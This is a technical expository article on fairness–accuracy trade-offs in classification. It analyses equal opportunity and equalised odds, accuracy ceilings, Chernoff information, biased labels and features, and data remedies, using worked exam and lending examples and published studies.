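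Zeng and colleagues prove that the cost of each further point never falls as the gap closes. The reason is that a bank can toss a coin to choose between two rules, which gives it the average of their accuracies and at most the average of their gaps. The best attainable accuracy at the midpoint is therefore at least as high as that average. In *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness*, the same researchers calculated the highest possible accuracy on artificial data with two normally distributed features:

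| Largest FNR gap allowed | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|
| 18 points | 80.5% |
| 12 points | 80.3% |
| 6 points | 79.8% |
| 0 points | 78.9% |

Reducing the allowed gap from 18 points to 12 lowers accuracy by 0.2 points, while reducing it from 6 points to 0 lowers accuracy by 0.9. A bank that accepts a gap of 6 points would therefore avoid more than half of the loss shown here.

A tolerance preserves less accuracy when there are no borderline applicants. In the earlier example with a yes-or-no signal and equal separability, the FNRs are 40% and 10%. To raise the lower rate, the bank must refuse people who have a 69% chance of repaying, because no approved applicant in that group has a chance closer to 50%. Each point by which the bank narrows the gap lowers accuracy by about 0.14 points, so closing half of the gap loses half of the total 4.2 points.

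The loss is also never more than the original gap multiplied by n1, because the bank can always remove the gap by randomly refusing some of the group 1 applicants it would otherwise approve. Each refused positive means one fewer correct decision, and each refused negative means one more. In the exam example, this limit is 4.4 × 0.25, or 1.1 points, and the best rule loses 0.44 points.

### A ceiling under equalised odds

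The limit on accuracy is simpler under equalised odds. Zhong and Tandon (2024) prove in *Intrinsic Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoffs under Equalized Odds* that the group whose positives and negatives are harder to tell apart then limits accuracy for the whole population.

Let π be the base rate of the whole population, and suppose that it is at most 50%. If both groups have the same error rates, overall accuracy is

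π × TPR + (1 − π) × (1 − FPR)

This equals 1 − π + π × TPR − (1 − π) × FPR. Since 1 − π is at least as large as π, replacing it by π in the last term can only raise the total, so

accuracy ≤ 1 − π + π × (TPR − FPR)

The largest difference between TPR and FPR that any rule can achieve within a group is V, the total variation distance between that group's positives and negatives. Accuracy is then at most 1 − π + πV. This holds with either group's V, so the smaller V gives the tighter bound. If positives are the majority, the same proof works with the two labels swapped.

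Suppose the bank allows each error rate to differ between the groups by up to ε. Decisions about the more separable group can then be at most ε more accurate than they would be with the less separable group's error rates. This raises the ceiling on overall accuracy by ε times the more separable group's share of the population. The same reasoning with the groups reversed gives a second ceiling, and the bank's accuracy can't exceed the lower of the two.

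For the exam groups, the ceiling is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.866, or 93.3%, which the college can reach. Equal opportunity allows 95.1% accuracy, so these limits don't apply to it.

Zhong and Tandon estimated the ceilings for three datasets that researchers often use to test fair classifiers, dividing people into white and other. COMPAS records whether 7,214 criminal defendants reoffended within two years. Law School records whether 4,862 applicants passed the bar exam, and Adult records whether 45,222 people had incomes above a threshold such as $50,000.

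| | COMPAS | Law School | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 44.3% | 52.2% | 24.5% |
| Distance within each group | 0.31 and 0.34 | 0.42 and 0.44 | 0.55 and 0.60 |
| Distance with groups pooled | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Ceiling, exact equalised odds | 69.5% | 72.4% | 89.0% |
| Ceiling, tolerance of 5 points | 72.3% | 74.3% | 90.9% |
| Ceiling, no fairness constraint | 80.1% | 81.4% | 91.4% |

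On COMPAS, the ceiling on accuracy falls by 10.6 points when the classifier must satisfy exact equalised odds. The actual loss of accuracy may differ, because the best classifier may be well below the ceiling, with or without the constraint. The ceilings equal the best achievable accuracy only in special cases, such as an unconstrained classifier when the base rate is 50%.

Most of the fall on COMPAS comes from the pooled distance, which is far larger than the distance within either group. This can happen if the features reveal group membership and the groups have different base rates, because guessing the group then helps to predict the label. But the pooled distance can exceed the larger within-group distance by at most the difference between one group's share of the positives and its share of the negatives. For the COMPAS estimates to be consistent, those shares must differ by at least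 21 percentage points, which requires base rates about 23 points apart. The Law School estimates also require a difference of about 23 points. If the real differences are smaller, some of the estimated distances must be wrong.

The within-group distances suggest a much smaller loss. If both COMPAS groups had a base rate of 44.3%, a classifier with no fairness constraint could be at most about 70.2% accurate. Requiring exact equalised odds would lower this maximum by less than a percentage point.

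Another weakness is that the estimated ceilings may be too low. Zhong and Tandon estimated each distance by training a small neural network to find the function that best separates positives from negatives. If the network doesn't find that function, then, apart from sampling error, both the distance and the ceiling are underestimated. They also trained three kinds of fair classifier, whose accuracies followed the ceilings closely as the tolerance changed. This is reassuring, but a better classifier might still exceed the estimated ceiling.

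### Losses on real data

Trained classifiers give more direct evidence. *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* compared three methods for equal opportunity on COMPAS and a law school dataset, again with white people as one group and everyone else as the other. The first method in the table uses the formula to set a separate cut-off for each group. Another adds a penalty for unfairness during training, using a smooth estimate of the gap. Adversarial training optimizes the classifier against a second model that predicts each person's group.

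| Dataset and method | Accuracy | Remaining FNR gap |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, separate cut-offs | 64.7% | 2.9 points |
| COMPAS, smooth penalty | 64.3% | 2.3 points |
| COMPAS, adversarial training | 62.4% | 15.6 points |
| Law school, separate cut-offs | 78.8% | 1.1 points |
| Law school, smooth penalty | 78.8% | 2.8 points |
| Law school, adversarial training | 74.6% | 4.4 points |

The most accurate method in the same COMPAS comparison was 67.2% accurate. It was designed for demographic parity but left the groups' approval rates almost 22 percentage points apart, so its accuracy is a rough guide to what a classifier can achieve without an effective constraint. Compared with that method, equal opportunity lowered accuracy by about 2.5 points on COMPAS. On the law school data, a method that left a 7-point gap in approval rates was 79.0% accurate, which suggests that equal opportunity lowered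 accuracy by about 0.2 points. Both estimates are approximate because the methods also differ in other ways.

Some reported accuracy losses come from the method used and could be avoided. On the law school data, adversarial training was 4.2 points less accurate than separate cut-offs and still left a larger gap between the groups. Anyone who used adversarial training alone to measure how much accuracy is lost to fairness would greatly overestimate the loss.

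Separate cut-offs do not produce exact equality on new data either. The tolerance in these tests was zero, yet gaps of 2.9 and 1.1 points remained. The classifier learns its cut-offs from a limited sample, and the test FNR depends only on the positives, who are just part of the test data.

The loss was also small in child welfare. *The Pursuit of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) examines a classifier that predicts whether returning a child to their family will succeed. The researchers adjusted each group's cut-offs to bring error rates closer together at three levels of risk. The overall measure of performance that worsened most was the false-positive rate at the low-risk cut-off, which rose from 62% to 64%. They considered this acceptable given the improvement in fairness.

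Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2021) reached a stronger conclusion in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness–accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*. They studied programmes in education, mental health, criminal justice and housing safety that could help only a limited number of people. Adjusting the selection for each group made the programmes substantially fairer with a negligible loss of accuracy. A likely reason is that the adjustment replaces people just inside the limit with people just outside it, whose estimated need is almost the same.

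The main example of a larger loss is the credit scores studied by Hardt and colleagues, where equal opportunity loses 7.2% of the maximum profit. But profit is a harsher measure than accuracy here, because a default costs the lender much more than a missed good loan. The lender must also match FNRs across four groups, and each extra group adds a constraint.

### Chernoff difference and the steepness of the trade-off

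Before training any fair classifiers, a lender might want to predict how much fairness would reduce accuracy. Nichani and colleagues tested whether the Chernoff difference could help predict this. They plotted accuracy against the FNR gap and compared each curve's steepness with the Chernoff difference of the underlying data.

They first drew 100,000 artificial scores from each normal distribution and trained simple classifiers with different assumed base rates. In one example, adding noise to the scores raised the Chernoff difference from about 1.3 to about 3.9, and the curve became steeper. In two others, the difference fell and the curve flattened.

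On the Adult data, with sex as the protected attribute, a separate logistic regression (a standard statistical classifier) was trained for each sex, and the weight on errors in the disadvantaged group was varied. The Chernoff difference was consistently low and the curves were very flat, so changing the weight could reduce the gap with little loss of accuracy.

Their image experiment used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The classifier had to distinguish 3s from 4s in one artificial group and 7s from 9s in the other. As the researchers added noise, the Chernoff difference fell and the curves flattened again.

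These results support a link, but they come from only a few datasets. The effect of the Chernoff difference is also harder to isolate because the noise changes the separability of both groups and the accuracy of every classifier at the same time.

For normal scores with equal spread, the link has a mathematical explanation. Suppose the groups have the same size and base rates of 50%. The best fair cut-offs on the log-likelihood ratio are then −log(1 − 4m) for the more separable group and −log(1 + 4m) for the other. Each group's FNR is Φ(−d/2 + τ/d), where d is the distance between its averages and τ is its cut-off. If the two values of d are not too different, setting the FNRs equal gives approximately

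log[(1 + 4m)/(1 − 4m)] ≈ 2D

where D is the Chernoff difference. This means that m is about ¼ tanh(D). The function tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, rises from 0 and levels off at 1. In the exam example, D is 0.875 and the approximation gives 0.176, compared with the exact value of 0.180.

Since m is the steepness of the curve at exact equality, the Chernoff difference nearly determines that steepness in this setting. The total loss also depends on the size of the initial gap. The table compares three pairs of groups with the same Chernoff difference.

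| Chernoff information of the two groups | FNR gap without a constraint | Accuracy lost per point at exact equality | Total loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 1.375 | 11.0 points | 0.18 points | 1.1 points |
| 1.125 and 2 | 4.4 points | 0.18 points | 0.44 points |
| 4 and 4.875 | 0.14 points | 0.18 points | 0.014 points |

The curves are equally steep at the end, but the total loss in the first row is about 75 times the loss in the last.

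The steepness also levels off once the Chernoff difference is large. It cannot exceed 0.25 here, and it is already 0.24 when D is 2. In Nichani and colleagues' example with a rising difference, the exact steepness at equality increases only from about 0.22 to 0.25. This fits their remark that the change is easier to see on a logarithmic plot.

The approximation fails when one group's features are nearly useless. With Chernoff information of 0.01 and 0.885, the difference is again 0.875, but the steepness is only about 0.085. Most people in the less separable group then have a chance close to 50%, so the college loses little accuracy by changing its decisions about them. With other distributions, unequal separability can cause no loss at all, as in the earlier example of yes-or-no signals.

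### Why losses range from nil to large

Menon and Williamson give an expression for the loss that explains most of this variation. In terms of accuracy, the loss is the sum of |2p − 1| over everyone whose decision the constraint reverses, divided by the size of the population, where p is the person's chance of repaying. Reversing the decision about someone with a 51% chance of repaying loses 0.02 correct decisions on average, while reversing it for someone with a 95% chance loses 0.9. The loss is small if the bank can close the gap by reversing decisions about borderline applicants.

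When the cut-offs move only a little, this leads to a simple approximation. Let G be the FNR gap without a constraint, written as a fraction. Let h0 and h1 be the density of positives at p = 1/2 in each group, so that h0 × 0.01 is roughly the share of group 0's positives whose chance is between 49.5% and 50.5%. A small m lowers group 0's cut-off by about m/(4n0) and raises group 1's by about m/(4n1). Together these moves close a gap of m/4 × (h0/n0 + h1/n1). Since the cost per point rises steadily from zero to m, the total loss is about half of m × G, which gives

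loss ≈ 2G² / (h0/n0 + h1/n1)

In the exam example, G is 0.044, h0 is 0.173 and h1 is 0.054. The formula gives a loss of 0.43 percentage points, and the exact figure is 0.44.

Because G is squared, halving the gap cuts the accuracy loss to a quarter if everything else stays the same. This is one reason measured losses are often hard to detect. With gaps of a few points and many borderline applicants, the loss can easily be smaller than the random variation between two test samples.

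Closing a large gap can also reduce accuracy only slightly. In the earlier example with normal scores 2 standard deviations apart and base rates of 50% and 20%, the FNRs differ by 22 points, but equal opportunity lowers average accuracy only from 86.5% to 85.2%. The loss is small because the features are weak enough to leave many applicants in both groups with a nearly 50% chance of being positive. Closing the gap loses no accuracy if enough people in one group have a chance of exactly 50%, as in the example of missing signals.

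More accuracy is lost when the gap is wide and few people are near the cut-off, as in the example with yes-or-no signals that pointed in opposite directions. In the example with 800 applicants, closing the gap removed all the accuracy gained by using the feature, but that was only 3.75 points.

A small overall loss can hide a larger loss within a minority group. When one exam applicant in ten belongs to the less separable group, that group loses 1.7 points of accuracy, but the overall loss is only 0.2 points, less than half the overall loss when the groups are the same size.

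## Whether the lost accuracy is real

All the losses calculated so far come from comparing a classifier's decisions with the available data. If the data misrepresent one group, a fair classifier might only look less accurate. Dutta and colleagues call it "problematic to measure accuracy with respect to data that reflects bias" and recommend scoring classifiers on ideal, unbiased data instead. They also prove that there are ideal data on which the fair classifier is the most accurate.

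The argument can be correct when the recorded labels are wrong, but it is much weaker when only the features are biased, which is the case Dutta and colleagues analyse.

### What the data are meant to measure

The idea of ideal data builds on *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016), which distinguishes three "spaces". Suppose a college wants to admit people with grit, meaning perseverance towards a goal. Grit belongs to the construct space, which contains the qualities the college would use if it could measure them correctly. In practice, the college has something like a score from a grit survey, which belongs to the observed space. The college's admissions decisions make up the decision space.

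Nobody can inspect the construct space, so any claim about it rests on an assumption. Friedler and colleagues describe two such assumptions, which they call worldviews. Under "what you see is what you get", the observations closely reflect the constructs. Under "we're all equal", the groups are essentially alike in the construct space, even if the observed data differ. A college can also adopt the second worldview as a policy, for example because it thinks the quality of a neighbourhood school should not count against applicants.

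Friedler and colleagues distinguish ordinary noise from structural bias. Ordinary noise can make decisions about everyone less fair, and standard statistical methods can deal with it. Structural bias distorts the differences between groups more than the differences within them. As an example, they cite research suggesting that the verbal questions in the SAT, an American admissions test, work differently for African American students.

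Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, apply the two worldviews to labels. A court may want to know who will reoffend, but its records show only who was arrested again. They say a model amplifies disparity if its acceptance rates differ between groups by more than the true labels do. They prove that equalised odds prevents this when the recorded labels are accurate, but may not otherwise. Since neither worldview is likely to be exactly true, they add a hybrid in which only a fraction α of the recorded difference between groups is real.

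Dutta and colleagues assume that the labels are accurate but the features are not. They cite Yeom and Tschantz to justify equal opportunity under this assumption, but Yeom and Tschantz's guarantee against amplifying disparity is for equalised odds and does not extend to equal opportunity. In the exam example, half of each group would pass, and the most accurate cut-off for each group admits half of that group. A common cut-off of 2 satisfies equal opportunity but admits 50% of the more separable group and 56.8% of the other. By Yeom and Tschantz's definition, this cut-off amplifies disparity, while the most accurate rule does not.

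### Building the ideal distributions

The remedy in Lemma 5 lowers the less separable group's cut-off and leaves the other group's alone. According to Theorem 2, there are hypothetical distributions for the less separable group that make this lowered cut-off the most accurate one and have the same Chernoff information as the more separable group. The fair rule then satisfies equal opportunity, measured by exponents, on both the given data and these ideal data.

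The proof builds these distributions by tilting the given ones:

ideal negatives ∝ P0(x)^(1−w) P1(x)^w

ideal positives ∝ P0(x)^(1−v) P1(x)^v

When w = 0, the negatives are unchanged. A w between 0 and 1 makes them more like the positives, and a negative w makes them less so. For normal scores with equal spread, tilting shifts the average but not the spread. In the less separable exam group, the averages become 1 + 3w for negatives and 1 + 3v for positives.

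The values of w and v follow in two steps:

1. The best cut-off is halfway between the two averages. For it to be 2, the averages must add up to 4, so w + v = 2/3.
2. To match the other group's Chernoff information of 2, the averages must be 4 points apart, so v − w = 4/3.

The only solution is v = 1 and w = −1/3. The positives still average 4, and the average of the negatives falls from 1 to 0.

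In the general proof, Dutta and colleagues also fix v at 1. They draw a line with slope τ, the fair cut-off, through the point on the curve Λ0 where u = 1. The line meets the curve again at a negative value of u, which is the required w. The Chernoff information of the ideal distributions then equals the fair rule's FNR exponent, which, by Lemma 5, already equals the other group's.

Changing the data reverses the ranking of the two cut-offs for the less separable group:

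| Cut-off | Accuracy on the given data | Accuracy on the ideal data |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 93.3% | 96.3% |
| 2 | 90.9% | 97.7% |

Dutta and colleagues offer two interpretations of the ideal distributions. The distributions could be the scores the college would have seen if the exam had worked equally well for both groups, or they could describe the construct space itself. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that the second interpretation assumes the more separable group's scores are already as informative as the construct space.

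### Choosing among ideal distributions

Many pairs of distributions could serve as the ideal, so Dutta and colleagues propose choosing the pair closest to the given data, measured by the average KL divergence of the ideal distributions from the given ones. The best rule for the chosen pair must also have the required FNR exponent on the given data.

This constraint is too weak. In the exam example, it only requires moving the midpoint between the averages from 2.5 to 2. Among tilted distributions, the closest solution lowers both averages by half a point, to 0.5 and 3.5. Its average divergence is 0.125, compared with 0.25 for the pair in Theorem 2. But the averages are still 3 points apart, so the group's positives and negatives are as hard to tell apart as before. On these supposedly ideal data, a cut-off of 2 gives the group an FNR of 6.7%, compared with 2.3% for the other group. To avoid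 this, the optimisation would also have to require equal separability, as Theorem 2 does.

Sharma and colleagues criticise the optimisation on other grounds: there is no known efficient way to solve it, and equal Chernoff information does not easily translate into the usual measures of fairness. They instead look for the nearest distribution on which the best classifier is fair at every cost ratio.

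Applying their definition to the exam, and changing only the less separable group, gives that group's negatives and positives averages of about 0.82 and 4.18, with a standard deviation of 0.84. The average divergence is only 0.04. Both groups have an FNR of 2.3% on these ideal data, but the less separable group's best cut-off is still 2.5. On the real scores, that cut-off rejects 6.7% of the group's positives, so the best rule on the nearest ideal data is the same one that violated equal opportunity on the real scores.

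### Why existence is weak evidence

Almost any cut-off is optimal for some distribution. Suppose the college wanted to raise the less separable group's cut-off to 3. It could keep the negatives' average at 1 and imagine that the positives average 5 instead of 4. On these hypothetical data, the group is as separable as the other one, both groups have an FNR of 2.3%, and a cut-off of 3 is 97.7% accurate. On the real scores, the same cut-off rejects 15.9% of the group's positives.

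Theorem 2 rules out this cut-off because the theorem's fair rule must also satisfy equal opportunity on the given data. But the college started with that requirement, and it provides no evidence that the given scores are wrong, or of how they are wrong.

The construction is therefore justified only if there is reason to think that the exam overstates the ability of people who fail and is right about people who pass. In common accounts of disadvantage, a test instead marks capable members of a group too low, so correcting it raises the scores of positives.

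Dutta and colleagues assume that noisier measurement is the cause, but this doesn't fit their own example, where all four curves have a standard deviation of 1. If instead the averages were 0 and 4 in both groups, and extra noise raised one group's standard deviation to 1.33, that group would again have a Chernoff information of 1.125 and an accuracy of 93.3%. The most accurate cut-off would then be 2 in both groups, and applying Lemma 5 would lower the noisier group's cut-off to 1.33.

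Theorem 2 would justify the cut-off of 1.33 by moving the average of the noisier group's negatives to −1.33 and leaving the group's wide spread unchanged. Removing the noise would instead narrow the spread to 1 and leave the best cut-off at 2. Better measurement would make the groups equally easy to separate, but it would not show that 1.33 had been the right cut-off.

Lowering the less separable group's cut-off from 2.5 to 2 admits about two extra people who go on to fail for every extra person who passes. If the labels are correct, as assumed, these failures are real, whatever made the exam less informative. Scoring the rule on ideal data replaces the applicants who fail with hypothetical ones who have lower scores, but the college has to decide about the real applicants.

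Whether the lost accuracy is real depends partly on what the college will know when it uses the rule. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025), which models how bias enters the data, distinguishes the case where the classifier has unbiased features when it makes its predictions from the case where the features are still biased. If next year's applicants will take a better exam, accuracy on the old scores is a poor guide to next year's accuracy, but if they will take the same exam, the college should expect the same loss as on the old scores.

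Poe and Elmestari (2023) argue that the trade-off is an external constraint and that much fairness research wrongly treats it as subjective. This criticism is fair when the labels are correct and the features can't be improved, but too strong when the labels are wrong.

### When the labels are biased

Wick, Panda and Tristan tested this second case by simulation in *Unlocking Fairness* (2019). They criticized researchers for citing biased labels as a reason to build fair models and then using the same labels to judge them. Since the true labels in real datasets are unknown, they simulated data based on COMPAS in which each person had both an unbiased label and a possibly biased one. They trained classifiers that enforced fairness to different degrees and tested each against both sets of labels. Fairer classifiers were less accurate on the biased labels but more accurate on the unbiased ones.

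The result depends on how Wick and colleagues built the data. They made the unbiased labels independent of group membership, which is the "we're all equal" assumption, and they measured fairness by demographic parity. If the groups have equal base rates, a rule that approves them at very different rates must be making mistakes. Wick and colleagues admit that the experiment can therefore seem to assume its conclusion. They reply that a random classifier is also fair, so greater fairness did not guarantee greater accuracy. This is correct, but the experiment still shows only what happens when the equality assumption is true, and they agree that their conclusions do not apply where it is false.

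*Unlocking Fairness* (2019) also proposed a training method that enforces parity on unlabelled data. In comments that NeurIPS published, a reviewer called the method's assumption that these data are fair a critical limitation, and objected that all the experiments used synthetic data. *How to be fair?* (2024) explains when the assumption matters. Biased labelling doesn't change anyone's features or group, so a model's approval rates are the same on biased and unbiased data. If the bias comes from who is in the sample, the approval rates can differ, and the method needs an unbiased sample to measure them.

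Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, studied equal opportunity itself and proved that it can recover the most accurate classifier from biased data. A small example shows how. Suppose 2,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B apply to the college. Half of each group would pass. The college has a yes-or-no signal, which appears for 80% of the positives and 20% of the negatives in both groups. The records wrongly list half of group B's positives as failures:

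| Group B | True passes | True failures | Recorded passes | Recorded failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the signal | 400 | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Without the signal | 100 | 400 | 50 | 450 |

Even among people in group B who have the signal, most now appear to fail, so the rule that best fits the records rejects the whole group. Equal opportunity prevents this because the college would also have to reject all of group A's positives, which would add too many errors. The fair rule that best fits the records accepts everyone with the signal in both groups, and this is also the best rule for the true labels.

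| Rule | Accuracy on recorded labels | Accuracy on true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Best fit to the records | 78.3% | 70% |
| Best fit with equal opportunity | 75% | 80% |

Equal opportunity actually raises accuracy by 10 points, but it would appear to lower accuracy by 3.3 points to anyone who scored the rules on the records.

The recovery works because the mistakes in the records are unrelated to the signal. The positives who keep their correct label are a random sample of all of group B's positives, so any rule has the same FNR on the recorded positives as on the true ones. The equal opportunity constraint is therefore still correct when it is computed from the flawed labels. Equalised odds would fail here, because mislabelled positives that the rule accepts are counted as false positives, which makes group B's FPR appear higher than it is.

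### The conditions for recovery

Blum and Stangl also allow for missing people. Let r be group B's share of the population and η the error rate of the best rule, which they assume is the same in both groups. Let b₁ and b₀ be the shares of group B's positives and negatives who remain in the data, and let ν be the share of those remaining positives whom the records mislabel. The fair rule that fits the biased data best is the true best rule if

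(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)b₁(1 − 2ν) − ηb₀] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)b₀ − ηb₁(1 − 2ν)] > 0

The first condition ensures that rejecting everyone doesn't fit the biased data better than the true best rule does, and the second ensures the same for accepting everyone. Both hold for any amount of this bias if group B is at most a third of the population and η is below 25%. In the example, recovery fails once group B makes up more than three-quarters of the applicants, because rejecting everyone then fits the records better.

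Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, proved that these conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. They also give a simple explanation of the result. If an applicant's true chance of being a positive is p, the chance in the biased data is

(1 − ν)p / [(1 − c)p + c], where c = b₀/b₁

An applicant's apparent chance rises with their true chance, p, so the bias changes the apparent chances but not the order of applicants within the group. A separate cut-off for the group can therefore undo the bias. In the example, mislabelling makes an 80% chance look like a 40% chance, and equal opportunity lowers the group's cut-off enough to accept these applicants again.

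Sharma and Deshpande extended the result to cases where the error rate varies between applicants, and to arbitrary distributions and types of classifier. Their extension requires the most accurate classifier on the true data to be fair already, and to remain the best by a large enough margin. Blum and Stangl likewise assume that the best rules accept the same share of each group and have the same error rate, so the groups have equal base rates and equal FNRs. These theorems show that equal opportunity can correct for biased records when it doesn't conflict with accuracy on the true data, but they assume that condition rather than prove it.

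They also concern a different kind of bias from the one in Theorem 2, since the labels or the sample are faulty and the features are correct. Mislabelling could still produce the pattern that Dutta and colleagues describe. In the example, the signal appears for 80% of recorded positives in both groups, but for 40% of recorded negatives in group B and 20% in group A. Group B therefore looks less separable, although the groups differ only in their recorded negatives.

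Mislabeled negatives would be a reason to leave the positives' scores alone and lower the negatives' scores. Suppose the true failures in the less separable exam group average 0, and a quarter of the recorded failures are really passes who average 4. The recorded failures would then average 1, as in the example. But their scores would form two humps, around 0 and 4, instead of one around 1. Dutta and colleagues also rule out this explanation by assuming that the labels are correct.

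### Later experiments

*ABCFair* (2024), a benchmark of fairness methods, includes a school performance dataset with both biased and unbiased labels. Among methods trained on the biased labels, greater fairness lowered accuracy on the biased test labels but raised it on the unbiased ones. The methods with the best results on the biased labels did worse on the unbiased ones. This is one dataset, but the reversal matches the simulations by Wick and colleagues.

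The apparent loss from a fair decision rule can disappear under an unbiased measure of success without turning into a gain. In a simulation in *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022), a fair rule did worse than an unfair one when both were judged by a biased stand-in for success, such as university grades. When they were judged by true potential, the two did about equally well, and the fair rule discriminated much less.

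*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) tested the effect of biased labels by relabelling some of the disadvantaged group's positives as negatives in the training data and measuring the gap in true-positive rates. Even a small amount of relabelling noticeably affected the gap, and relabelling had a much larger effect than removing members of the group from the data. When label noise was weak, leaving the disadvantaged group out of the training data entirely gave a fairer model than including it with faulty labels.

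*Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a paper on property tax assessments, accepts that a trade-off between fairness and accuracy can be inevitable in theory. But it cites research that improved both by collecting more data or correcting for bias in existing data.

### What would show that a dataset is biased

Unequal separability does not prove that the records for group B in the example are wrong. They could be entirely correct, in which case the signal is less informative for that group and equal opportunity really does lower accuracy by 3.3 points. We can't determine whether the records are correct by analyzing them alone, so the evidence has to come from outside them.

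To check its labels, the college could reassess a random sample from both groups in a way that avoids the suspected bias, for example by having examiners re-mark anonymous scripts. In criminal justice, researchers can compare arrests with other evidence about who commits crimes. Yeom and Tschantz cite evidence that Black Americans are more likely than white Americans to be arrested for the same crime, which is a reason to doubt rearrest as a measure of reoffending. To check whether people are missing from the data, the college could compare its training records with the full list of applicants.

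Finding some mislabelled people is not enough to justify equal opportunity as a correction. For Blum and Stangl's result to apply, the records must mislabel high-scoring and low-scoring positives in the group at about the same rate. If they mostly mislabel low scorers, the people still labelled positive score higher than the group's positives as a whole, so the measured FNR is too low. The groups' most accurate rules for the corrected labels must also have nearly equal FNRs. If those FNRs differ, equal opportunity reduces accuracy on the true labels too.

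To check the features, the college would need a better measure of ability for a sample of applicants whose outcomes it already knows. If Theorem 2's ideal distributions are right, people in the less separable group who fail will score lower on the better measure than on the exam, while those who pass will score about the same. If those who pass score higher instead, the exam has been underrating them, and this particular construction is wrong. Even if it is right, the college will keep making the extra errors until it can use the better measure in admissions.

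## Better features, added noise and the causes of low separability

With a better measure of ability, the college could reject fewer deserving applicants without admitting more who fail. The right measure depends on why one group's positives and negatives are hard to tell apart.

### Why a group can be hard to separate

The best-known explanation is an unreliable test. In 1972 the economist Edmund Phelps described employers who judge workers by a test that measures skill with some error. If the error is larger for one group, employers put less weight on that group's individual scores and more on its average, so its best workers get less credit for a high score. Later economists pointed out that this doesn't lower the group's average pay if employers hire everyone and both groups are equally skilled on average. But a college admits only some applicants, so an unreliable exam affects who gets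 in.

Averaging scores from repeated exams reduces the added noise. In the earlier example, extra noise raised one group's standard deviation from 1 to 1.33, and its best accuracy was 93.3%. If that group's applicants sit the exam twice, with independent noise each time, averaging the two scores halves the extra variance and raises the best accuracy to 95.5%. With many sittings, it approaches the other group's 97.7%.

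Repetition doesn't help if the features are a poor choice for the group. A bank may rely on mortgage payments because most borrowers in group A have had a mortgage. If most people in group B rent, even perfect mortgage records would reveal almost nothing about them, and the bank would need their rent payments instead.

In the original exam example, negatives in the less separable group score 1 point higher than the other group's negatives. If those scores are accurate, they know more of the material and fail the course for a reason the exam doesn't cover. A second sitting would give much the same scores. This group and the noisy one both have a Chernoff information of 1.125, so the college can't use that number to decide whether to repeat the exam or look for a different measure.

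### Too few records or too little information

A real bank may also treat a group badly because it has too few records to learn from. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, separate this problem from uninformative features by splitting each group's error into three parts:

- Noise comes from the limits of the features. It is the error that remains even with the best possible prediction.
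- Bias arises when the usual prediction, meaning the majority vote of models trained on many different samples, differs from the best one.
- Variance arises when models trained on different samples disagree with the usual prediction.

Suppose 70% of the applicants with certain features would repay, and 80% of possible training samples lead to a model that approves them. Approving is the best prediction and also the usual one, so bias is zero. The average error is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 70%, or 38%. If every training sample led to a model that approves them, the error would fall to 30%, and only new features could reduce it further.

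The paper's formula splits the 38% differently, into 18 points of noise and 20 of variance, because it scales noise by how often the models agree with the best prediction. Chen and colleagues say that noise cancels out when an analyst compares two models. This is true for squared error but not always for error rates, because there the scaling factor depends on the model.

The gap between two groups is then

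gap = |difference in noise + difference in bias + difference in variance|

More records reduce variance, and a more flexible model can reduce bias. Chen and colleagues prove that if the noise differs between groups, a model can close the gap only by using new information or by adding bias or variance. This is another form of the conflict between equal opportunity and accuracy. With unlimited records and a flexible enough model, each group's FNR matches that of its group-optimal classifier, and a fair cut-off adds bias to at least one group.

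To find out which part dominates, an analyst can train models on larger and larger samples and fit a curve of the form αn^(−β) + δ to each group's error, where n is the number of records. The first term shrinks as n grows, while the constant δ is the error that more records can't remove. δ may include some bias as well as noise.

Chen and colleagues tried this on the Adult income data, where a model that did not use sex missed 38.8% of high-earning men and 44.8% of high-earning women. Increasing the training sample from 1,000 to 10,000 people reduced the gap in false negative rates by 40%. The fitted curves suggested that a gap of about 4 percentage points would remain with unlimited training data, but such extrapolations are uncertain, as a simulation in the paper's appendix illustrates.

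Noise in overall accuracy is a poor guide to equal opportunity. In the same data, by one method's estimate, the lowest possible error rate was 10–19% for men and 4–7% for women, yet women had the higher FNR. About 30% of the men and 10% of the women had high incomes, so a model can be right about most women by predicting a low income, and every mistake it makes that way is a false negative.

The right remedy varied between datasets. In a study of 13,244 book reviews, ratings were harder to predict for books by women, which received 18% of the reviews. Adding features reduced the error without closing the gap, but adding reviews of women's books brought the error for those books below that for men's. When a model used clinical notes to predict deaths among cancer patients in intensive care, its error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups. More records seemed unlikely to help there,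 so Chen and colleagues recommended collecting other information, such as laboratory results, but did not test whether it would close the gap.

### What a new feature must add

Dutta and colleagues show in their Theorem 3 that a new feature increases a group's separability, measured by Chernoff information, if and only if it carries information about the label beyond what the existing features provide. This means that among people in the group with the same existing features, positives and negatives must sometimes differ in the new one.

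For the proof, let x be the existing features and x′ the new one. Among people with features x, let a(x′) be the frequency of x′ for negatives and b(x′) its frequency for positives. The sum in the definition of Chernoff information becomes

Σ over x of P0(x)^(1−u) P1(x)^u × [Σ over x′ of a(x′)^(1−u) b(x′)^u]

1. For any u between 0 and 1, a^(1−u) b^u is at most (1 − u)a + ub, and the two are equal only when a = b.
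2. Frequencies add up to 1, so adding this inequality over all x′ shows that the bracket is at most 1. It equals 1 only if the new feature has the same distribution for positives and negatives.
3. If that is true for every x, the new feature changes nothing, and Chernoff information stays the same.
4. If it is false for some x, the whole sum falls at every u between 0 and 1, including the u where the old sum was smallest. The new minimum is therefore lower, and its negative logarithm, the Chernoff information, is higher.

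A debt-to-income ratio adds no information if the bank already has both debts and income. It could still help a model too simple to work out the ratio, but only by reducing the model's statistical bias.

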